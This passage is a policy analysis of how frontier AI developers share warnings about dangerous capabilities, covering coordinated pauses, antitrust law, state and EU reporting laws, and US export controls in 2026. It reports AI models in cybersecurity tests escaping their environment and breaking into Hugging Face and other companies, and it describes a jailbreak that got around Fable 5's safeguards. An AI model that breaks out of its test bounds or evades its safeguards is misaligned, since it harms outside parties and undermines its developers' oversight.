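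Related models give different results for close races. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, shared risk can fall when a very hostile laggard catches up, because the laggard no longer has to use a technology before making it safe. *The IAEA Solution* studies a bargain in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. For AI, a leader could offer useful research to rivals that agree not to build a certain capability. This offer would reward restraint rather than disclosure, but it would make warning about the capability less risky for the leader.

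### Coordinated pausing

A warning can't speed up a race if everyone who receives it has agreed to stop. In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme along these lines. Felstead summarizes it as follows:

1. Developers, or a third party, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it. The developer also pauses work on similar models and doesn't publish related research.
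3. The other developers receive a warning, and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers study the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

Something like step two has already happened at one company. In July 2026, an OpenAI model in a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its training. OpenAI's competitors had no obligation to pause theirs.

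Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI has argued that democratic governments, rather than companies acting alone, must set the rules.

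Verifying a pause matters a great deal. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that share the risk of a disaster. When that risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms can't observe one another well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the others will give up first. A pause would therefore need inspections. It would also need agreement on what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

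### The antitrust problem

The Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition. But they condemn some kinds automatically, including most agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. A pact to stop developing and releasing models could easily look like one of these. Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of their scheme, and Felstead assesses the legal risk of each:

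| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | High |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's separate contract with the same auditor | Lower, but still real |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

The features that would make a pause work would also make it look illegal. In a later article, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead points out that commitments, warnings, inspections and penalties for cheating are all evidence of an agreement. Safety may not be a good enough excuse. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead allows that a court might be more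 lenient about catastrophic risks, but a company's lawyers would still worry about years of litigation and triple damages.

Warning a rival is much safer legally than agreeing with it to stop, because courts would normally weigh the benefits of a warning. The Forum's agreement shows that developers can share information under existing law. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, but only those already on the market. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that fear of antitrust scrutiny may explain that limit. Commercial secrecy could explain it just as well.

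Still, antitrust uncertainty seems to discourage some useful cooperation. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked the public about replacing them. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept Forum members from even discussing how to counter distillation. New guidelines would help, but they would not bind private plaintiffs.

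### A proposed exemption

On July 23, 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Schiff and Banks, 2026), which would create an antitrust exemption. It borrows from the exemption in the 2015 cybersecurity act, but covers capability findings much more clearly. Companies could exchange information about an AI model's potential to help substantially with a chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapon, even if the model was still in training. The exemption would cover a report of a test result even without a working exploit.

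The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce such risks, if they first told the Justice Department about the risk and the planned restriction. The exemption comes with conditions:

- The companies must act in good faith, with no more than an insubstantial part of their action serving any other purpose.
- If someone sues, the companies have to prove that they met this test.
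- A company that receives information must have internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.
- The Justice Department can ask a court to stop a plan that would probably increase the overall risk.

One such plan might be a pause by careful developers that lets a careless one take the lead. An earlier version, which Latta (2026) offered in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, lacked this last safeguard. It would have sent notices to the FTC as well, and let either agency remove the exemption by finding that the companies were acting in bad faith.

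The bill would probably do more for warnings than for pauses. A warning about a biological capability can have an almost purely protective purpose. A pause changes when products reach the market, so the developers taking part would have trouble proving that commercial motives played no substantial part. They would also have to prove this in the lawsuit they wanted to avoid.

The bill also does little to inform the government. Companies that only exchange information wouldn't have to notify it. Those planning a joint delay would have to describe the specific risk, but the Justice Department could use that notice only to decide whether to seek a court order against them. Officials apparently couldn't use it to warn power companies. A better version would let officials pass the warning to defenders, while still forbidding them to use it to punish the AI companies.

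The *Just Security* article defends the bill and argues that its safeguards make abuse highly unlikely. The article's authors had developed a similar proposal, and their institute advised the bill's sponsors. When AI companies asked for a wider exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The suspicion is reasonable, since the companies asking to slow down together are already in front. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had tried to pass an exemption as part of the annual defense bill.

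### Developers outside the Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's channel doesn't reach everyone who might build a dangerous model. SpaceXAI is not a member, and neither is any startup. In February the Forum said it planned to try sharing information with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers. The proposed exemption would help because it would cover companies of any size, including those that can't afford a long legal review.

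Chinese developers are harder to include in information sharing. The Forum's published plans don't mention them, and the proposed exemption lists AI development by China among the risks that American companies could cooperate against. American companies are also subject to export control law, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what it lets them share.

Yet Chinese developers may be the most likely to reach the same capability next. In testimony quoted by Just Security, Meserole said foreign models now match new American capabilities within four to six months, down from 12 to 18 months in the past. Many of those models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. A warning shared only among Forum members therefore gives defenders a few months to prepare.

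In the model of technology races, sharing information during a decisive race is most dangerous when the rival is close and hostile. An American developer would have little reason to send a Chinese competitor evidence of a new capability, and no reason to send the method behind it. Safeguards and safety tests would be less risky to share.

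## State and European reporting laws for frontier AI

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require AI developers to disclose some information to governments, whereas members of the Frontier Model Forum choose what to tell one another. The three state laws require reports of certain incidents and regular summaries of the risks from models that developers use internally, but none requires a developer to report a dangerous capability as soon as it finds one.

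California's SB 53 was the first of these state laws and took effect in January 2026. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify", in which developers design their own safety practices and the state checks what they say about them. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's note. Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists January 1, 2027 as the effective date of both newer laws.

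All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

### What counts as an incident

The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. Any of these qualifies:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
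- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behavior, and must show that the risk of catastrophe has materially increased.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm to which the model contributes by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control.

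These definitions leave out most of what a government would want to know early. If thieves stole a model that could help design a pathogen, the developer would not have to report the theft as an incident until somebody got hurt. A test result showing that the model has this ability does not count as an incident.

In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, according to the text of *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) in AGORA, an online library of AI laws. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by leaving its suspicions unconfirmed. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, and the developer must then tell whichever authority is best placed to respond, such as the police.

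The report can be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. On the California and New York forms, the developer must also state whether it was using the model internally.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, and a dangerous capability is more likely to show up in these summaries. They are due every three months by default. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois must approve the change.

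Suppose a developer tests an unreleased model and finds that it can attack power grids without supervision. If the developer then assesses the danger of letting its staff and its other software use the model, the state receives a summary of that assessment. Officials would probably learn that the capability exists and perhaps see some of the evidence, but the law would not require the developer to include the method. This is close to the right mix of information for a regulator.

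However, the summaries have several weaknesses as a warning system. They can arrive late, since a developer that makes a discovery the day after sending a summary could wait almost three months to send the next. If foreign models catch up as quickly as Meserole estimates, that wait could take up at least half the time defenders have to prepare.

The summaries also concern risk from internal use rather than everything a model can do. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen may pose little risk while only the developer's staff can use it. The developer could therefore honestly rate the risk as low, even though the model would be very dangerous if somebody stole it.

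Finally, the duty covers "any assessment" the developer makes but sets no minimum standard for assessments. Developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess internal use, but they write the framework themselves. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company can therefore reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

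A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new frontier model. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but must keep the full version for five years. Claude Mythos Preview would probably count as deployed even though Anthropic withheld it from general release, because outside companies were using it on their own software. A developer that keeps a model internal, or shares it only with outside testers, doesn't have to publish anything about it.

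| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incidents also go to the attorney general |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| May the state pass on incident reports? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May it pass on internal-use summaries? | Not mentioned | Yes | Not mentioned |
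| First public figures on incidents | From January 2027 | From January 2028 | By January 2029 |

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing for their ability to carry out cyberattacks left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models were responsible. One was an unreleased model more capable than any model the public could use. Nobody appears to have told the models to attack another company.

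This looks like exactly the kind of event that an incident law should cover. Yet Arnold and Llerena conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under any of the three state laws. (Only California's was in force at the time.)

Three of the four kinds of incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the breach caused none of these. The last kind, deception, has several conditions, all of which must be met:

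1. *The model deceived its developer.* The models got around restrictions that OpenAI had set, which could count as deception. But they may simply have used every means available to finish the task, and public accounts did not establish whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. *The developer had not designed the test to bring out this behavior.* OpenAI was testing cyberattack skills, but in a closed environment and on a set task. It apparently didn't plan for an attack on a real company, so the breach probably meets this condition.
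3. *The behavior showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.* This is the hardest condition to meet. The financial damage was limited, and the event was a long way from one that kills dozens of people or destroys $1 billion in property.

A prosecutor could answer the last point by noting that the definition names an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe. Still, the wording leaves a company's lawyers plenty of room to advise against reporting. Arnold and Llerena also note that the test is circular. A developer often has to investigate to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown, and the report is meant to produce that information.

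Even a mandatory report could have left out most of what officials needed. They would have wanted to know how secure the test environment was, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether it had seen earlier warning signs and how it planned to resume testing safely. OpenAI published a summary voluntarily, but Hugging Face had already announced the breach. A company whose model escaped without leaving a victim would have less reason to report it.

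Other US laws fill only a few of the gaps. Public companies must tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and every state requires companies to notify people whose personal data has been exposed. But Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no general US duty to disclose alarming behavior discovered in testing. They also report that Anthropic has disclosed break-ins by its Claude models at three companies during cybersecurity tests, so the OpenAI case was not isolated.

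### Confidentiality without immunity

In return for a report, the states mainly offer confidentiality. Journalists and rivals can't obtain incident reports or internal-use summaries through public-records requests. In California and Illinois, only officials with a specific need may see the summaries, while New York limits them to authorized staff.

None of these laws gives a developer immunity for what it reports. The exemptions apply to public-records requests and do not create a privilege like the one American hospitals have for their safety reports. Someone suing a developer could therefore ask a court to order the company to hand over its report. The final text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) rules out private lawsuits for breaking the act itself but preserves every right people already have under other laws.

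The states also don't restrict how officials may use a report against the company that sent it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to send an incident report to the attorney general as well as to the emergency agency. New York's office must consider forwarding the reports it receives to the attorney general. In both states the attorney general enforces the law, so a developer's report can reach the office that could take it to court. Under a similar arrangement, American pilots reported very little until NASA took over collecting the reports.

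The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception protects a company that honestly underestimated its model, but not one that admits it tested the model too late.

Although the states may not need to offer much in return for these compulsory reports, developers still decide what to test and whether an event qualifies. They have good reason to read the law narrowly if an honest report can only hurt them.

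### The price of silence

In California, a large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation. New York allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that passed the Illinois Senate had the same limits as New York's, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

In the earlier formula for when reporting is worthwhile, F is $1 million for a first violation, which is less than a day's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Even if discovery is certain, a developer that cares only about money will report only when the net cost of reporting is below $1 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the limit falls to $100,000. A delayed product launch could cost far more than either amount. Bad publicity would add to the cost of being caught, but if an honest report leaked, bad publicity would add to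 the cost of reporting too.

California and New York can fine only large developers for not reporting. A startup that trains a frontier model with investors' money and earns less than $500 million has the same duty to report incidents, but it faces no fine under these provisions for failing to do so.

The chance of discovering a violation may also be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement has to rely on news stories, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions.

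Illinois will do better from 2028, when large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require precautions, such as having the auditor read them on its premises without taking notes. This is a sensible form of tiered access. However, the audit covers the part of the act on safety frameworks and internal-use summaries, not the part on incident reports. An auditor could confirm that a developer sent its summaries without checking whether it had kept quiet about an incident.

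### When an employee speaks up

If a company doesn't report a danger, the state may have to learn of it from an employee. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

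An employee who sues for retaliation needs to show only that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to employees who use it, and share the complaints with directors every quarter.

For dangerous capabilities, this protection is broader than the company's duty to report. A safety researcher can warn the attorney general about a model that could help make a bioweapon even if nothing has happened that the company must report. No other part of SB 53 gives the state a way to learn of such a finding immediately.

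The whistleblower protection in California's frontier AI law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains models, or a security guard who sees something alarming, may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects those employees if they report violations, but it may not help when a company has kept quiet about a dangerous capability, because keeping quiet may be legal.

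The list of protected recipients also omits the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that collects the reports. The Illinois Senate's bill protected the same group of employees and added the state's emergency agency to the list. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on the state's other laws.

### The European rules

The EU AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, falls into this category. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that a model will reach it. These notices give officials a list of models to watch, but don't reveal what the models can do.

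More detailed duties are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta declined.

Before a signatory puts a new model on the EU market, it normally has to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes the model, how the company developed it, the tests for severe risks and their results, the safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The report is much closer to a full capability finding than anything the American states collect. It contains plenty of evidence and may reveal some of the method.

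The EU's Model Reports are thorough, but their weakness is timing, because they cover models that are about to be released. A developer that finds a dangerous capability halfway through training and keeps the model for internal use may not have to send the AI Office a report. The states receive summaries about internal models, but these contain little detail. A developer could therefore have an alarming finding about an unreleased model for months before any of these governments saw the detailed evidence.

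The act also requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code sets deadlines for the first report, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

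The Hugging Face breach fits the five-day category better than it fits any of the states' definitions, because the category doesn't require death, injury or deception. It is less clear whether the duty extends to a model the developer has never put on the EU market.

Article 78 of the act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, request only information they strictly need, and keep it secure. The act doesn't offer immunity either, but it comes closer to leniency than the other laws because the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

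EU fines are also far larger. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. The duties began in August 2025, but under the act's timetable the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

The act also extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it, and the AI Office has an online channel for anonymous tips.

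### Who else should see the reports

A state emergency agency can do little about a model that threatens the national electricity grid, and it may have no one on staff who can judge the evidence. It therefore matters a great deal whether the state can pass on what it receives.

California and Illinois let officials send incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. These clauses don't mention internal-use summaries, which are more likely than incident reports to contain a capability finding. Arnold and Llerena find this omission confusing, since the federal government will take the lead on serious threats to national security. They argue that companies and states have already borne most of the burden once a report exists, so it makes little sense to leave it in a state office that can't act on it.

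New York's office may send both kinds of document to other governmental entities. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already have, which could give the states a secure channel. New York's unusual choice of a financial regulator to oversee AI could help here. But New York might do most of the sharing, because California and Illinois don't have such broad permission to share.

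The case for caution is that these documents could do harm if they leaked. California's legislature justified the public-records exemption by saying that the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety. Sharing them with all fifty states would make a leak more likely, and a breach of a single shared platform could expose every report.

A developer that sends a summary to New York in confidence also can't be sure which agencies will read it later, or whether one of them will restrict its product. The New York office may consider risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a document, but it doesn't have to. California and Illinois officials must "strongly consider" these risks when they pass on incident reports.

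Sending internal-use summaries to one federal body with technical expertise seems easier to justify than sending them to every state. Officials in Illinois don't need the results of tests of a model's biological capabilities, but federal scientists might be able to check them. States could still receive a short warning when they needed to act, such as to protect a local water system.

Article 78 lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may learn things about American models before any American agency does. A developer's Model Report might then reach the US government through the EU.

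### How many reports have arrived

California has not published a count of the reports it has received under SB 53, so nobody outside the state government can say how well the law is working. From January 2027, the state must produce an annual summary of incidents with company names removed. New York's summaries will begin in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

The definition is so narrow that the first figure could easily be zero. A zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious events fell outside the definition, or that companies did not report them. The required summary also leaves out internal-use assessments, so the public may never learn how many officials received or whether they acted on them. Publishing the number of assessment summaries, and the number that led to a follow-up question, would reveal almost nothing about any model.

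### Proposals for change

The Hugging Face breach changed the politics of SB 53. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

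Arnold and Llerena make the most detailed case for a new kind of incident report. They would:

- require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody was harmed;
- give an agency the power to adjust these categories, demand details and investigate;
- let a company send a brief notice while it deals with an emergency, and the full account afterwards;
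- set minimum standards for risk assessments;
- allow companies to combine and anonymize some reports.

The first of these would bring dangerous capabilities directly into the incident system, but it would also bring back the problem of vague definitions, because nearly every new model is more capable than the last. An agency would have to specify which test scores indicate advanced capability and revise those scores often. Anonymity would help less than Arnold and Llerena hope, since so few companies could have built a given model.

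New York could adopt some of this without a new law, because its office can consider additional reporting requirements that would improve safety and transparency. California's emergency office has no comparable power to widen the definition of an incident, and the state's yearly review of definitions covers only which models and developers fall under the law. Changing what developers must report in California would probably take a vote of the legislature.

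*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, work out how to sort the reports by urgency, and strengthen its ability to evaluate models. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the outcome, including one to the California office that receives the reports and another to Anthropic. These moves give the group practical knowledge but are also a reason to want other opinions.

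On November 18, California's governor announced recommendations to expand incident reporting, have the state set baseline safety standards, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. The recommendations are not law, but the governor has already signed separate bills that set up a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors.

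Independent testing during training would reveal more capability findings than a longer list of reportable incidents would, because a developer could no longer be the only one to know about them. It would raise the chance of discovery, d, which is the weakest part of the present system. But the main recommendations include no new protection for companies that report. Because a report could lead to a shutdown order, a developer would have more to fear from reporting honestly than it does now, and more reason to argue that a worrying result doesn't need reporting.

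## The US federal government and AI developers in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government imposed export controls that forced something close to an emergency shutdown. It did so after one company told officials about a problem with another company's model.

Anthropic released that model, Claude Fable 5, on June 9. It had built Fable 5 on the more powerful Mythos 5 and added safeguards to keep the public from using Mythos 5's full cyber abilities. Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy then called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

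According to David Sacks, a presidential adviser who has publicly attacked Anthropic, the White House asked the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and Amodei declined. On June 12 the Commerce Department put both models under export controls.

### The Fable 5 order

The order barred Anthropic from giving either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreign national inside it, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said this forced it to disable both models for everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. The programmer Simon Willison ran a script to find out when he would lose access to Fable 5, which happened at 9:59 p.m. (Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). The government relied on an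 existing law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Miami Herald.

Officials complained about both the jailbreak and Anthropic's reaction to it. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official says that the administration was alarmed when another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that it then failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed Anthropic's response.

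Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no specifics and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and said it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that if every developer had to recall products over such narrow problems, essentially all new releases would stop.

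The evidence on the jailbreak's severity favors Anthropic. A reporter interviewed in PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* said many security experts who had seen Amazon's report thought the government had overreacted. Still, Fable 5's safeguards had other weaknesses. On the day of the release, the UK's AI Security Institute reported "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, one that defeats all of a model's safeguards.

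The two sides had also been fighting for months. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, because the company wanted to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) describes officials' anger that Anthropic had publicly dismissed Amazon's report and enlisted an expert they saw as a political opponent. Sources told Axios that personality differences had helped turn a technical problem into a hasty order. The case shows that nobody had set the consequences of a report in advance, but it doesn't show what they would typically be, because a developer on better terms with the White House might have been treated more gently.

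### The settlement

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days. In a letter described in Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to:

- look for security risks and address them;
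- cooperate with the government on protocols for its current and future models;
- report malicious activity to the government.

The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change, so Anthropic could lose access to its market even if it keeps every commitment.

Anthropic also said it would let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks and a shared response plan. Such a scale would have helped in June, when Anthropic called the jailbreak minor and officials treated it as an emergency.

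### What the order taught each side

Amazon risked little by reporting, because the consequences fell on Anthropic. Outsiders with access to a model can therefore be a good source of warnings, and they raise the chance that someone discovers what a developer has kept quiet. But a company could use an exaggerated warning to hurt a competitor. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose agreement covers jailbreaks, but Jassy called the cabinet directly. The independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have graded the jailbreak before anyone acted on it.

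A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. That source has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the account is right, Anthropic's cooperation and the government's approval did very little to protect the company three days later.

The lost sales were probably much larger than any fine for failing to report. If a model earned $5 million a day, 18 days offline would cost $90 million, 90 times California's maximum fine for a violation. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the threat of another shutdown could have hurt those plans.

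The episode affected other developers too. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners and delayed the full launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal".

The government learned that it could extract commitments from a leading developer in under three weeks. It also learned that export controls are imprecise, since a rule meant to keep a model from attackers also cut off defenders. A British member of Parliament complained that dozens of hospitals and companies in Britain had lost access overnight, and a European Commission spokesperson said that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

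### Testing before release

President Trump had already signed a gentler scheme on June 2. Executive Order 14409, which also created the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* emphasizes that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The process has four parts:

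1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out cyber operations.
2. The director of the NSA decides, with the help of the results, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to select the partners who get early access.

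The government can produce its own evidence, which is more reliable than a developer's summary, without needing to know how the company trained the model. It can also use the 30 days to protect its networks, much as a software vendor uses an embargo to write a patch.

The developer gets some influence over the choice of partners and perhaps some goodwill. The published descriptions of the order mention no safe harbor for a developer whose model does alarmingly well on the tests. The Fable 5 order, which came ten days later, gave developers reason to want one. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a pathogen would not qualify a model.

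### Secret tests

The order gives a minor role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that had agreements with the leading developers to test their models. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the government only has to consult CAISI's parent agency, NIST, about the benchmark and the framework. OpenAI and others argued that a civilian agency should do the testing. The NSA has more technical experts, but it has its own uses for a model that is good at finding flaws.

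A civilian tester can also publish its results more easily. The UK AI Security Institute's report on Mythos Preview let any defender learn roughly what the model could do, without giving attackers the method. If the scores come from a classified benchmark, a hospital gets a warning only if an official decides to pass one on.

The administration has kept the rules secret as well as the tests. It presented the final framework to companies in early August but didn't let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop*, so they have had to rely largely on memory. One source said the definition of a covered model amounted to trusting developers to know when they had made one. The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models.

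Semafor reports that critics of the secrecy argue that nobody approves drugs or tests cars by secret methods, and that the public can't trust an evaluation it knows nothing about. Semafor's columnist replies that the government isn't hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. The columnist sees the real purpose as giving the government a head start on new cyber capabilities, and thinks it makes sense to keep this private.

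The government has good reason to hide the test questions, because developers could train models to do well or badly on questions they had seen, and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might give attackers ideas. But if the science is as immature as Semafor suggests, the government needs outside experts to catch its mistakes, as other laboratories eventually did with the supposedly new botulinum toxin. It also has little reason to hide the procedure. Officials could publish who runs the tests, when a developer should come forward, what may happen afterwards and how many models they have tested, without revealing any questions or scores.

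### Models that never reach the process

The framework applies to models that a developer plans to release. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's AI policies, argues in *Under the Radar* that the framework therefore does not cover the most capable models. Companies use new models internally while they add safeguards and cut running costs. The institute estimates that in early 2026 these internal models were about two months ahead of anything the public could use. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and officially released it four months later.

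The June export controls had the same gap. They named Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so foreign employees barred from those two models could apparently have used a better, unannounced one. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor to Mythos in late June. It adds that the government knows nothing about the work of some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, because they have never released a model.

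The claim is mostly right, with two qualifications. The order lets developers and officials discuss whether a model "under development" is covered, but doesn't make clear whether the government can test such a model. California also receives summaries of the risks from internal use, but its law doesn't mention passing them to federal officials.

The institute proposes three remedies. The government could interpret the existing framework as covering internal models, require companies to hand them over for testing, or have companies report regularly on what their best internal models can do. The reports would include benchmark scores, known vulnerabilities and the amount of computing power in use. In each case, the duty would begin when a model matched or beat the company's own best on the classified benchmark, whatever its stage of development.

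This is a clearer trigger than "dangerous capability" and would stop a company from avoiding disclosure by calling a model unfinished. The institute suggests monthly reports. If internal models are only two months ahead of public ones, the quarterly summaries that the states require could easily arrive after the release. But a company's best model is not necessarily dangerous, so the trigger would also need a minimum score to keep weaker developers from filing pointless reports.

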